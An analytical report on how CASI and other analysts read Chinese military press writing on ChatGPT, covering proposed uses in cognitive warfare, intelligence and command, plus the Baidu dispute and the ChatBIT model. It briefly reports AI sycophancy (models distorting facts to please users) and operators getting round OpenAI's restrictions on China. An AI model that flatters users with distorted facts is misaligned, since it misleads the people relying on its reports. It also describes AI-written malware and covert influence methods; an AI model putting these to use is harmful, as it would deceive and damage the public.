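# China Aerospace Studies Institute analyses of Chinese military writing on ChatGPT and generative AI

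## What CASI published in 2023 and which Chinese articles it used

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) is a US Department of the Air Force research institute within Air University, at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. It studies China's air, space and missile forces and the civilian industry that supports them. In 2023 CASI published a small group of papers and translations on Chinese military thinking about artificial intelligence and about influencing the minds of opponents. Only one of them, *China's ChatGPT War*, is about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. In that paper, published on 21 August 2023, the CASI analyst Josh Baughman drew on eleven Chinese press articles to identify seven ways China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), might use such software. He also gave reasons why the PLA might adopt it slowly.

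ChatGPT is generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or video using patterns learned from training data. It runs on a large language model, which developers train mainly on text. Chinese writers often say "large model", a broader term that also covers systems trained on other kinds of data.

The Chinese writers fitted ChatGPT into an existing idea, "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's name for war shaped by AI. The PLA expects this stage to follow mechanized war and then war built on information networks. Elsa Kania, an American analyst who wrote about the concept before ChatGPT existed, describes operations in which weapons act with considerable autonomy, forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere work as one, and commanders direct them through close links between brain and machine. Much of this was still an expectation. But the phrase is politically important. Chinese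 leaders have stressed it repeatedly since 2022, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American site on defence and foreign policy.

### The 2023 publications

CASI ranks research and translation from primary sources first among its tasks. It uses unclassified Chinese-language material to learn how people in China discuss these subjects among themselves. By October 2017, it was already describing its output as a mix of long reports and short briefings. It also teaches, runs courses on the PLA for US government staff and helps with wargames, so its papers have a professional audience in the US military.

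The first 2023 item is *How China Wins the Cognitive Domain*, from January, which CASI lists in its *CASI Quarterly update #1 for 2023* (2023). The "cognitive domain" is the human mind treated as a battlefield, and cognitive warfare tries to change how an opponent's leaders, troops or public perceive, think and decide. On 7 April, Baughman and Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, followed it with *China Gears Up for Cognitive Warfare* in Defense One, an American defence news site. The article describes Chinese work on wearable technology and psychological support meant to make the PLA's own troops harder to manipulate (Singer and Baughman, 2023).

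Baughman's translation of the Interim Measures, the Chinese government's rules for generative AI services, came out over the summer. The rules took effect on 15 August, and *China's ChatGPT War* appeared on 21 August. The last of the group is another Defense One article, *China's Social-Media Attacks Are Part of a Larger 'Cognitive Warfare' Campaign*, published on 17 October. In it, Baughman and Singer (2023) argue that the PLA treats cognitive warfare as equal to war in the air, at sea and in space. They also wrote a third piece, on a coming "ChatGPT for robotics" that could bring humanoid robots onto the battlefield, but it is undated on Defense One's author page and may not be from 2023.

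These publications are a series only in a loose sense. The January paper and the Defense One articles are about influence and morale, and the translation is of a civilian regulation. Only Baughman's August paper focuses on ChatGPT in war.

CASI's introduction to *China's ChatGPT War* starts with the American debate. It cites Bill Gates, who had told a German newspaper that ChatGPT was as significant as the invention of the internet, and Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who had asked the service's scientific advisers to consider military applications of generative AI. It also mentions Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department had set up to bring such systems into defence. Baughman then turns to China, where military media had published "a multitude of articles on the topic". By this account, the Chinese writers were doing in public roughly what the Pentagon was doing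 at the same time, which is less warlike than the paper's title suggests.

Baughman quotes translated phrases and sentences from the Chinese articles, so readers see only the words he picked, in his English, without the surrounding paragraphs. CASI publishes complete translations in a series called "In Their Own Words", but it appears never to have published any of the eleven articles in full. The four quarterly updates for 2023 list six translated texts, including the Interim Measures, an anti-espionage law, a piece on language in cognitive operations and, in the *CASI Quarterly update #4 for 2023*, a work on Xi Jinping's political thought. None of the six is a military essay on ChatGPT. On CASI's website, the ChatGPT tag leads only to the August paper, and the AI tag adds policy documents and talks.

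### The Chinese sources

Most of the eleven articles come from PLA Daily (Jiefangjun Bao), the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. The translator's notes to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a later essay from the same paper, contain the fullest short description of it in English. PLA Daily dates from 1956 and has circulated publicly since 1987, but its readers are mainly serving soldiers and members of the People's Armed Police. Its editors check what they print against military and party positions. It publishes news as well as signed essays by officers and military academics. By April 2023 it had run more than 70 instalments of a column on intelligentized warfare, so an essay about a new AI product was not unusual for its readers.

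Baughman's endnotes date most of the articles between February and May 2023. Two are from papers outside the armed forces: China Youth Daily, which belongs to the Communist Youth League, and China Aerospace News, a paper of the state space industry. Officers can write for them, but "PLA media" is not quite the right label for either paper. In a smaller slip, Baughman cites Li Jiajun's article as PLA Daily, but the web address he gives leads to a sister paper, probably China National Defense News.

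One of the eleven articles is easy to identify from a sentence Baughman quotes, which describes using AI to wreck a government's image, divide society and bring down a regime. He cites it to an April article. *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* (Irene Zhang, 2023), written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates part of an essay by Mao Weihao that contains the same sentence in milder English. Zhang's May 2023 selection draws on the same press in the same months. Apart from Mao's essay, its overlap with Baughman's sources is uncertain, but it gives a good idea of who was writing and about what.

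| Date | Author | Position | Outlet | Subject of the translated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2022 | Zhang Zhiwei | Lecturer, PLA Nanjing Political College | PLA Daily | Uses of generative AI for the side that starts a military action |
| 21 March 2023 | Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie | National University of Defense Technology | PLA Daily | Algorithms that profile people and choose what they see |
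| 4 April 2023 | Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan | Academy of Military Sciences | PLA Daily | Political slant in ChatGPT and its effect on users |
| 13 April 2023 | Mao Weihao | Lecturer, Army Command College | PLA Daily | ChatGPT in intelligence work and cognitive warfare |
| 14 April 2023 | Wang Wenbo | Opinion columnist | Jun Zhengping Studio, the PLA's social media brand | American use of generative AI against other countries |
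| 9 May 2023 | Wang Ligong and He Bing | Not stated | PLA Daily | Five tactics for winning contests of opinion |

China's armed forces had publicly discussed ChatGPT before Mao's essay. Baughman's endnotes include PLA Daily essays from March, and Chen and Xu had written about ChatGPT by name nine days before Mao, including the share of Chinese text in its training data. Zhang Tong's South China Morning Post article, *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, therefore cannot be right that Mao's essay was the first such discussion, though the claim still circulates. The essay may well have been the first that foreign reporters noticed.

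Baughman also wrongly presents a US military exercise as recent. The article he cites for it is from July 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The exercise may still be a fair example of US forces trying out AI, but it doesn't show what they were doing with tools like ChatGPT.

### Seven uses, and four of them in detail

Baughman groups his findings under seven headings: human-machine interaction, decision-making, network warfare, the cognitive domain, logistics, space and training. Human-machine interaction means, roughly, software that turns ordinary-language orders and reports into something a machine can act on. Baughman thinks this use would add most to the PLA's strength. Both it and decision-making concern intelligence and command, while the cognitive domain is the subject of a large separate literature. Network warfare, logistics, space and training are narrower topics.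 The fullest public summary of his findings is in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, which also includes an interview with him.

Network warfare covers attacking and defending computer systems. The Chinese writers expected generative AI to help attackers write malicious code, produce believable fraudulent messages and make malware that changes its form to get past security software. They also thought the attacks might become so sophisticated that only other AI systems could stop them. William Burns, then director of the CIA, had also told Congress earlier in 2023 that foreign intelligence services would use the technology for this sort of deception, as The Washington Times (2023) noted in its report on the paper.

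Logistics is the least dramatic of the proposed uses and perhaps the most believable. Generative AI would allocate resources, run warehouses, plan supply routes and spot waste faster than staff can. It would also forecast what units will need and draw up a budget for buying it. But armies and companies have long had software for most of these jobs, and a language model is not obviously better at finding the shortest route or the right level of stock. It could let a supply officer ask a question in plain words and get an answer drawn from several databases at once. That would save time, but the benefit is modest compared with the talk of a revolution in warfare.

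The writers saw two uses for generative AI in space programs. It could monitor the health of satellites, which move too fast and send back too much data for people to follow closely, and it could help engineers design launch vehicles and spacecraft. Both are tasks for technicians more than for commanders, and a civilian space agency would want AI for the same purposes.

The PLA has very little recent combat experience, and the writers hoped AI could help make up for this in training. An officer would describe a battle in simple language and the software would build a simulation of it, which the PLA would then enrich with records of past exercises and fresh intelligence. Officers could practice many more situations this way than exercises allow. But a simulation depends on the knowledge of war that goes into it, and Baughman observes that the PLA's lack of combat experience leaves it short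 of accurate data for training AI. Officers could therefore learn habits that would fail against a real enemy, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the mistake.

The seven headings are Baughman's own grouping of the proposals and predictions in the articles. Overall, he thinks China wants to be first, or close behind the first, to bring generative AI to the battlefield, but that the PLA will hold back until it trusts the technology.

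### What a newspaper essay is evidence of

Irene Zhang points out that the Chinese public hardly reads the military press, apart from the occasional essay that goes viral. The press matters as training and educational material for the PLA's own people. In April 2024 the US Navy's counterpart to CASI translated Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, from the newspaper People's Navy. In a note that supports Irene Zhang's point, the translator describes the series it came from as a means of helping naval personnel understand intelligent warfare and the party leadership's demands about it. The eleven press articles are therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants its officers to think about, and of which ideas an author can publish without trouble from an editor.

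Newspaper essays are poor evidence of PLA doctrine. For that, analysts use the textbooks of the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University, which CASI calls authoritative and the PLA uses to train its cadets. The weight of a newspaper essay depends on who wrote it. Mao Weihao was a lecturer at a staff college. Hu Xiaofeng, co-author of the 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence (AI at the level of a human mind), was a professor who had held the rank of major general and had designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Yet even his full-page article on whether such machines would escape human control had no visible sequel. Its translator judged that PLA writing over the following year moved to practical matters such as procurement. If Hu's essay had so little visible effect, a lecturer's essay cannot be strong evidence of policy.

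The essays also don't establish what the PLA has bought or put into service. Much of the writing is exhortation. In 2026 PLA Daily was still urging the armed forces to adopt AI faster, citing the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, according to Liu Zhen of the South China Morning Post. Such an appeal is, if anything, a sign that its author thinks too little has happened so far. PLA Daily also prints warnings. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes an article in the newspaper about AI models that distort facts to please their users. Quoting only the appeals or only the warnings could make the PLA look reckless or timid.

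It is also often unclear whose plans an essay describes. In their March essay, Huang, Wu and Jiang attribute some of their boldest claims to "foreign militaries", and Irene Zhang remarks that they never specify whether they hope to use these techniques or expect to face them. This ambiguity matters a great deal in the material on cognitive warfare. Some of the essays also misstate facts, carelessly or perhaps deliberately. Wang Wenbo wrote that Reuters had released thirty deepfake videos during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when the news agency had in fact identified thirty deepfakes and reported on them. Zhang suspects that Wang changed the verb on purpose, since other Chinese outlets had it right. An essay like this is evidence of its author's attitude, but not a reliable source on what happened in 2019.

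Baughman's method is still reasonable, because armed forces do not publish their plans for new software, and arguments in the military press are some of the earliest signs an outsider can get. But he found a list of ideas, and each needs separate evidence from contracts, exercises or tests before anyone treats it as a programme.

### Reception

Some of the coverage lost that distinction. The day after the paper came out, The Washington Times reported that the PLA "is building AI weapons-related systems in seven main areas", treating Baughman's headings as a list of projects and the essays as disclosures of work in progress. Further down, the same article does give his conclusion that the PLA would wait until it could trust the technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine was closer to the paper and gave nearly as much space to the obstacles as to the uses.

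*CASI Quarterly update #3 for 2023* (2023) lists coverage of the findings by Taiwan's Liberty Times, which credited them in its headline to the US National Defense University instead of Air University. It also lists Chinese-language reports from Yahoo News and the Epoch Times, along with coverage by the Hong Kong Post, a Polish site, and the Royal Australian Air Force, which posted a short summary. According to the Australian summary, the challenges of data and trust lead to a need for international regulation, a theme that neither of the two American reports mentions.

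CASI names two Chinese institutions, the China Command and Control Society and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that carried an item under the same headline about a US Air Force think tank's analysis of how China's military uses generative AI. A third Chinese site published an item on how the United States sees China's "ChatGPT war". Chinese authors had written about ChatGPT partly because they worried about what the Americans would do with it. An American analyst then read their work for signs of what China would do, and Chinese institutions passed his reading on to their own audience.

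## Generative AI in cognitive warfare

The PLA's interest in cognitive warfare is older than ChatGPT. When CASI published *How China Wins the Cognitive Domain* in January 2023, Chinese officers had barely begun to write about ChatGPT, but they had already spent years on what the PLA calls "cognitive domain operations". According to Chinese writings found by Baughman and Singer, the aim is to "capture the mind" of an enemy, preferably without a war.

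*Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), testimony by an analyst at the American research organisation RAND to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, traced how the idea developed. In the mid-2000s the PLA divided its influence work into the "Three Warfares" of psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Cognitive domain operations updated that scheme for an age of AI and social media. A war ends when the losing side's leaders decide to stop fighting, so some PLA theorists conclude that the most efficient way to win is to influence that decision directly. The work they propose includes understanding and steering an enemy's thinking, sharpening the minds of one's own troops, and building computers modelled on the brain.

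Baughman and Singer's claim that the PLA ranks the cognitive domain equal to air, sea and space is probably too strong. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, one group of PLA researchers argues that the domain is important, but their view was not official policy in early 2024. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of war, but not cognition. The PLA's standard dictionary dates from 2011, before the vocabulary of cognitive warfare became popular.

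### What the software would add

In the August paper, Baughman writes that software could deceive by imitating particular people, such as senior officials, or by flooding a whole society with false news, pictures and video that play on people's fears and suspicions.

Other Chinese articles from 2023, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga translates in part, explain how this might work. Zhang Guangsheng wrote in July that generative AI could forge a political figure's face, voice and expressions, and could tailor material to the tastes of its target. In April, Zhou Zhongyuan and two co-authors had described "social bots", automated social media accounts with a personality and a political position. The bots would post, reply to other users and hold long conversations. Zhou works at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA, so he is closer to the engineering than most essayists.

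In the June issue of a military magazine, Chen Changxiao and colleagues discussed using ChatGPT to create "information cocoons", closed circles of people who hear only one side. They wrote that creating these circles used to be expensive, and that defenders could spot the attempt because operators had to use topics that were already popular. They expected ChatGPT to make the work cheaper, faster and harder to notice, because it could sort people into small groups and write for each of them.

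On this view, generative AI helps mainly by making the accounts that spread a false story look much more like real people. It doesn't make the story itself more persuasive. The PLA would benefit more than most, since its own writers have long complained about its poor foreign-language skills and weak grasp of other cultures. But a PLA Daily article in May 2023 warned that AI struggled with puns, historical allusions and cultural symbols, and that it made things up.

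Baughman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this use was "something they can do today", and he was right that the PLA had the capability. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also thought that the PLA could use freely available models or get around OpenAI's restrictions on users in China, and that even the original ChatGPT would be good enough. But six months after Baughman's remark, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations. He suggested that public sources might not reveal such use, that the PLA might be slow to adopt the technology, or that it might have decided the technology was not worth the trouble.

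### Plan or fear?

Irene Zhang's translations for ChinaTalk contain both Chinese plans and fears of American ones, sometimes in the same article.

Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan, of the Academy of Military Sciences, saw generative AI mainly as a threat. They argued that whoever chooses a model's training data controls the attitudes in its answers. By their figure, Chinese text made up only 0.1% of ChatGPT's training data, so they expected its users to absorb an American outlook. They thought a free and friendly assistant would make people dependent on it, as cheap software had in the early years of the internet. It would also embed values in apparently neutral information, meet emotional needs in ways that narrowed people's thinking, and supply "standard answers" that users could not avoid if they needed the technology. Their recommendations were defensive: protect data, stay calm and build Chinese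 products. A year earlier, however, Chen had written in PLA Daily that "command of cognition" was important to winning wars.

It is harder to tell whether the March essay by Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie is a warning about foreign militaries or a recommendation to the PLA. They describe a loop in which an armed force gathers data on a person's finances, communications and habits, builds a profile, groups the person with similar people and sends each group tailored material. The force then watches how the person behaves and adjusts the profile. For important individuals, the goal is to make them doubt decisions about a war and lose hope about its course. They attribute the data-gathering, and the belief that spreading an ideology can cause social disorder, to "foreign militaries". Five days earlier, however, Jiang had co-written another PLA Daily article, "How to Achieve Precision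 Strikes in Cognitive Domain Operations", and that title doesn't sound like a warning about foreign militaries.

On 9 May, Wang Ligong and He Bing recommended such methods for China's own use, writing of what "we" should do to "the enemy". They wanted Chinese communicators to speak first, since first impressions last, and to address foreign audiences in terms those audiences would accept. They also recommended mixing truth with falsehood so that an opponent could not check it, and approaching a goal indirectly when a direct attempt would fail. They called for using new technology to profile opponents individually and in groups, study their interests, behaviour and relationships, and send them material to change their attitude to war. Huang and his co-authors had attributed very similar methods to foreign armies seven weeks earlier.

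Generative AI hardly features in Wang and He's plan. They mention ChatGPT as a sign of how much AI is changing the world, but the tools they list are big data, cloud computing, the Internet of Things and blockchain. Huang and his co-authors likewise describe a technology that long predates ChatGPT, algorithms that choose what people see. In their article, Chen Changxiao and colleagues link generative AI to attack more openly, arguing that ChatGPT would make offensive operations more covert and easier to work into daily life.

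Beauchamp-Mustafaga read more widely than either Baughman or Irene Zhang and found that much of the PLA's writing was about an American threat. He thinks the fear is sincere. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party and its first duty is to keep the party in power, and the Arab Spring had convinced many in Beijing that social media could bring down governments. But he warns against treating the fear as an excuse. In 2022, two authors in a military journal urged the PLA to have the courage to use social bots for "information bombing" of an enemy's networks, presenting this as an answer to Western smears. The US Defense Department similarly says that Beijing considers its own influence operations defensive when they oppose what it sees as foreign subversion.

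Fear of American methods can lead to Chinese planning, since an officer who believes that the Americans are already doing something can argue for doing it too. It still matters whether a passage expresses fear or a plan, because an analyst who quotes a description of American methods as a Chinese proposal reports an intention that the author never stated.

PLA authors discuss the release of deliberately biased models only as a threat. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found none who called for China to release models deliberately biased towards the party. Chinese rules on political content would still give Chinese models some of that bias. Chen and Xu accused the Americans of roughly the same thing.

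Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), civilian scholars in China, are more even-handed. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security"), they argue that generative AI makes cognitive warfare more effective for every country that uses it. They expect false information to change and spread faster than people could manage by hand, to have a lasting polluting effect on what the public reads, and to raise the risk of conflict between states.

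### A disputed quotation

Baughman attributes the sentence about wrecking a government's image and bringing down a regime to an article by Shen Bilong dated 11 April 2023. Irene Zhang's version, which has the same steps in the same order, comes from Mao Weihao's essay of 13 April.

Two people are unlikely to have written that sequence independently. Shen or Mao may have copied the other, or both may have taken it from an earlier text. PLA authors do reuse material. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that Zhou Zhongyuan and Chen Changxiao each published the same text twice within months, but they were reusing their own work. Alternatively, Baughman's endnote may cite the wrong article. Only comparing the two Chinese originals could settle the matter.

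Accounts differ on who would do the overthrowing, which matters more than who wrote the sentence first. In Irene Zhang's translation, Mao writes about people in a "target country" without naming the attacker, then turns immediately to the US military's plan for linking its forces through shared data and to a RAND study of AI for that plan. Irene Zhang concludes that he "clearly implies" American use. Zhang Tong, in the South China Morning Post, presented the same essay as a discussion of how China's own forces might benefit from ChatGPT. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the sentence is followed by Baughman's remark about what "they" can do today, where "they" refers to the Chinese.

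Irene Zhang's reading fits this passage better, because the only armed force mentioned in the next lines is American. Zhang Tong's reading is fair for the essay as a whole, since Mao also discusses uses any army might want, such as sorting intelligence. But the sentence is weak evidence of a Chinese plan to bring down foreign governments. The advice from Wang and He is less dramatic, but it is better evidence of what PLA authors wanted their own side to do.

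### Li Bicheng and the PLA's own tools

A 2018 article by engineers at Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit for influence work, is better evidence of intention. It covers the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need and discusses social media platforms popular in Taiwan. Taiwan later accused the PLA of interfering in its 2018 election.

*Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a 2024 RAND report by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, is about a researcher who had been designing such tools for years. Li Bicheng spent most of his career at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at the civilian Huaqiao University. He still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA money. By 2016 he was working on a system to create and distribute false content, and he called openly for the ability to carry out "online information deception".

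In 2019 Li and a researcher from Base 311 wrote that the PLA's existing posts were mechanical and took no account of the supposed author's personality, job or age, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. Li proposed a single system in which software would both write and deliver the posts, and by 2020 he was also modelling how to simulate such campaigns. Before ChatGPT existed, Li had described a problem that language models are good at solving. His papers don't have the ambiguity of the newspaper essays, because he was designing a tool for China to use.

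RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), a newsletter item on the study, says that Li "may be" the military's leading expert in the field and that China's results have been "limited so far". The Washington Times (2024) described the same study in much stronger terms, reporting that Li was leading the armed forces into adopting AI and that AI tools had "greatly increased the impact" of PLA operations against the United States.

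Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have found PLA procurement requests for deepfake tools, software that makes convincing false video or audio of real people. These requests are firmer evidence of PLA interest than any essay, since somebody in the PLA wanted the capability enough to ask suppliers for it. They don't show that a supplier delivered a working product, or that anyone used it on a foreign audience. The PLA may also want deepfakes to train its own people to detect them.

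Chinese military researchers have obtained capable models. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how they adapted a freely available American model. The version it discusses was for intelligence, situational analysis and mission support, not propaganda.

### Police, other agencies and the effect on audiences

Many Chinese bodies, including the PLA, probably run influence operations online. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also lists the party's Propaganda Department and United Front Work Department, the foreign ministry, the ministries of state security and public security, and the internet regulator. Outsiders can rarely tell which one runs a given account. Even when Taiwan made its accusation about the 2018 election, it offered no public evidence.

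The early cases of Chinese operations using generative AI do not specifically implicate the PLA. Microsoft reported in September 2023 that suspected Chinese accounts had been using AI-generated images since about March. That December, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described a pro-China campaign on YouTube that used AI-generated voices. Taiwanese officials blamed the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, for videos in which artificial presenters attacked President Tsai Ing-wen before the January 2024 election.

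OpenAI's reports add evidence from ChatGPT users' accounts. *Beijing Exploits Western AI to Wage Global Information Warfare*, published by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, summarises one investigation in which OpenAI found Chinese operators producing posts against Cai Xia, a prominent critic of the Chinese Communist Party, and Spanish-language articles against the United States for Latin American media. OpenAI also found AI-based monitoring of online discussion of sensitive subjects, with the results allegedly going to Chinese embassies and intelligence agencies. Human Rights in China attributes all this to the party, which is too broad an attribution to show that the military was involved.

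OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a more specific case, involving Chinese law enforcement. Johnson, in *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, says that an official regularly used one ChatGPT account to edit reports on "cyber special operations". These reports revealed a campaign to harass and silence critics of China at home and abroad. The official also asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but it refused. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* repeats CNN's description of the account as a kind of diary of the operation.

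Much of this was office work. The official used a chatbot to tidy up reports on a campaign, which is very different from the automated mass production of false video in Baughman's paper. The refusal supports one part of Chen and Xu's warning, that an American company's choices would shape what its model did for Chinese users. But OpenAI can see only activity on its own service. An operator who is refused there can turn to another model, and an army running its own copy of a free model would not appear in OpenAI's records.

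Even a large operation may change few minds. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023), in *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, describe a Chinese network that Meta exposed. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of its fake accounts, but the network had used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil to extend its reach, so the follower count is a poor measure of its real readership. People still seemed to be running the network by hand, and its real-world results were marginal.

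Some evidence suggests that AI helps influence campaigns attract attention. Microsoft found that the AI-made images drew more engagement from genuine users than earlier material, and the YouTube campaign reached an unusually large audience. Neither finding measures a change in anyone's beliefs or votes. The videos about Tsai reportedly got little traction. China's wider efforts to influence Taiwan's 2020 election, before such tools were common, also seem to have achieved very little.

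Beijing has kept paying for this work anyway. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that its propagandists may welcome any covert help because their open propaganda is so badly received. Or officials may believe Xi Jinping wants to see these operations, and so fund them even though they don't work.

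## Generative AI in intelligence analysis and command decisions

Baughman puts the intelligence proposal under the broad heading of "human-machine interaction". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary, the heading covers everything from software that helps analysts read large amounts of material quickly to a joint combat system that plans tasks, assigns objectives and strikes targets.

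Mao Weihao's ideas, set out in an April 2023 essay, were relatively modest. Haver (2025) summarises them in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. In peacetime, ChatGPT would be a virtual assistant that helped analysts find valuable items hidden in the mass of information on the internet. In war, it would automatically combine battlefield intelligence into one report on the overall situation, saving intelligence staff work and helping combat personnel plan.

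Using the assistant in wartime is riskier because staff would rely on it when they had no time to read the reports themselves, so a mistake could spread much further before anyone noticed. In peacetime, an analyst can check the assistant's summary against the original web page.

In November 2023, Tang Shanhong and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences published a more detailed proposal for using generative AI in intelligence on foreign defence technology. They wanted it to introduce analysts to unfamiliar technical fields, find connections in large bodies of data, suggest alternative scenarios and check analysts' conclusions for bias. They expected it to assist analysts, not replace them, and recommended introducing it gradually and measuring the results.

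Using software to question an analyst's conclusions is a better idea than using it only to read faster. But Haver points out that developers will probably favour models that follow the party line, and may train them on analysis that is already biased. Such models would be a poor check on their users and could reinforce a reported tendency in China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners.

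### From reports to a plan

In the command proposal, the software suggests actions as well as describing the battlefield. Baughman drew on two essays, one by Hu Yushan and one by Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling. The process follows the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how a commander responds to events. The software collects reports from sensors and units, then assesses the threat. It turns the commander's requirement into several draft plans and compares them. The commander chooses one, and the units act on it.

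In an invented example, a commander asks an AI system for three options for getting fuel to the northern battalion by six tomorrow morning. The system gathers drone pictures, patrol reports and the weather forecast. One patrol reported that the eastern bridge was intact, but a flood has since damaged it. Relying on that report, the system rates the eastern road as the safer of two. It then drafts three plans, two of which cross the bridge, and ranks one of those two first because it is the fastest. The commander still makes the choice, but the comparison of plans is wrong because it assumes the bridge is intact.

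A missing report could do the same damage and be harder to spot. If nobody has looked at the western road since noon, the draft plan may describe it as fluently as if a patrol had just driven along it. The commander would need to see which report each assumption rests on and how old it is. Asking for more options wouldn't help, since they would all draw on the same reports.

In an August 2024 article in PLA Daily, Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing compared large models to encyclopedias, which can be consulted only on what is already in them. Liu and Wang thought such models could write intelligence briefs and predict changes on the battlefield, but only if people kept supplying fresh intelligence. Sun Yazhou and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences studied how information moves through a command system in *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered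 Command and Control* (2024). They expected the software to greatly improve battlefield awareness and decision support, but warned that its limits as a source of intelligence could have catastrophic consequences.

### Could cut-off units act on their own?

Baughman also suggests that these tools could make command less centralised, letting units cut off from headquarters act more independently. The Chinese essays support the claim that commanders could choose a plan faster, but the inference about independent units is Baughman's own, and he cites no Chinese source for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine nevertheless lists "decentralized command" among the PLA media's ideas, which makes it look like a Chinese proposal.

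The closest Chinese passage is probably in the part of Mao's essay that Irene Zhang translated. Mao describes a RAND report on software that would extract intelligence from speech and text and send it to squad commanders and even individual soldiers. But the report was about an American command concept, and sending information to a squad doesn't authorize it to make decisions.

It is harder for the PLA to give junior officers permission to act on their own than to give them good planning tools. Its units typically have a political officer alongside the commander, and Party committees make the major decisions. This system is meant to keep the armed forces under the Party's control, and a junior officer with a good planning tool would still have to work within it. Headquarters could even use the software to extend its control by training a model on approved plans and sending it out with every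 unit. A commander who lost contact with headquarters would then get roughly the answer headquarters would have given.

There are practical difficulties too. A unit that has lost contact can't use a model on a distant server, so it would have to carry its own. Cheung reports that PLA experts are prioritizing smaller models that can run on limited equipment near the front. But the unit would also stop receiving outside intelligence, which by Liu and Wang's argument would make its model less useful when the commander most needed it. Baughman's inference is a reasonable account of what the technology might allow, but weak evidence of how the PLA intends to command its forces.

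### The Baidu dispute

In January 2024, a dispute over a Chinese research paper showed how easily a proposal can be mistaken for a working system. Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University had published the paper in December 2023, proposing an AI "agent" that would predict how a battle might develop. On 12 January, the South China Morning Post reported that their laboratory had created a "physical link" between its own AI and two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark.

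Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 11.5% the following Monday, reducing the company's value by about HK$36 billion. It was the largest drop since 2022, according to TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024). Baidu denied any partnership with the university and said that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the public version.

The South China Morning Post later withdrew its reference to a "physical link" and wrote instead that the laboratory had "tested its AI system" on the two chatbots. The amended version of *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* still describes an existing military AI that writes its own prompts without human involvement.

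The Chinese paper doesn't support that description. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, a newsletter article that quotes the paper at length, found that the "experiments" were three prompts and three answers. The researchers described American and Libyan forces to Ernie and asked how the Americans would attack. They then asked how Libya should respond, and Ernie suggested concentrating air defences around likely targets such as Tripoli and Benghazi. For the third prompt, they gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War.

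Pekingnology is a hostile critic, but the passages it quotes support its main point. The researchers themselves called their work "a preliminary idea and attempt" and complained that Ernie's answers were too general. The test was also poor because the Libyan case was based on American operations in 1986, which Ernie's training data could have covered. Even a correct prediction might have been drawn from that data.

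### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a chatbot intended for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material. The researchers considered existing language models too prone to inventing facts for direct use in this work. They therefore collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune Llama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that the American company Meta had made available. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular job.

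The Japan Times (2024), reporting on a Reuters investigation, described the work as coming from institutions linked to the PLA. That is correct, but four of the six authors were at civilian universities in Beijing, and the other two were at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences.

The authors compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also built on Llama-13B. ChatBIT did better on all four of their measures:

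| Measure | What it compares with a reference answer | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of matching words | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words in the same order | 1.59 |

These scores show that ChatBIT's wording was somewhat closer to the answers the researchers wanted, but they don't directly measure whether an answer is true. Changing the date or place in a good answer could lower each of the four scores very little, although a wrong place could ruin an intelligence report. ChatBIT was also likely to score higher than Vicuna, a general chatbot, because it had trained on military dialogues.

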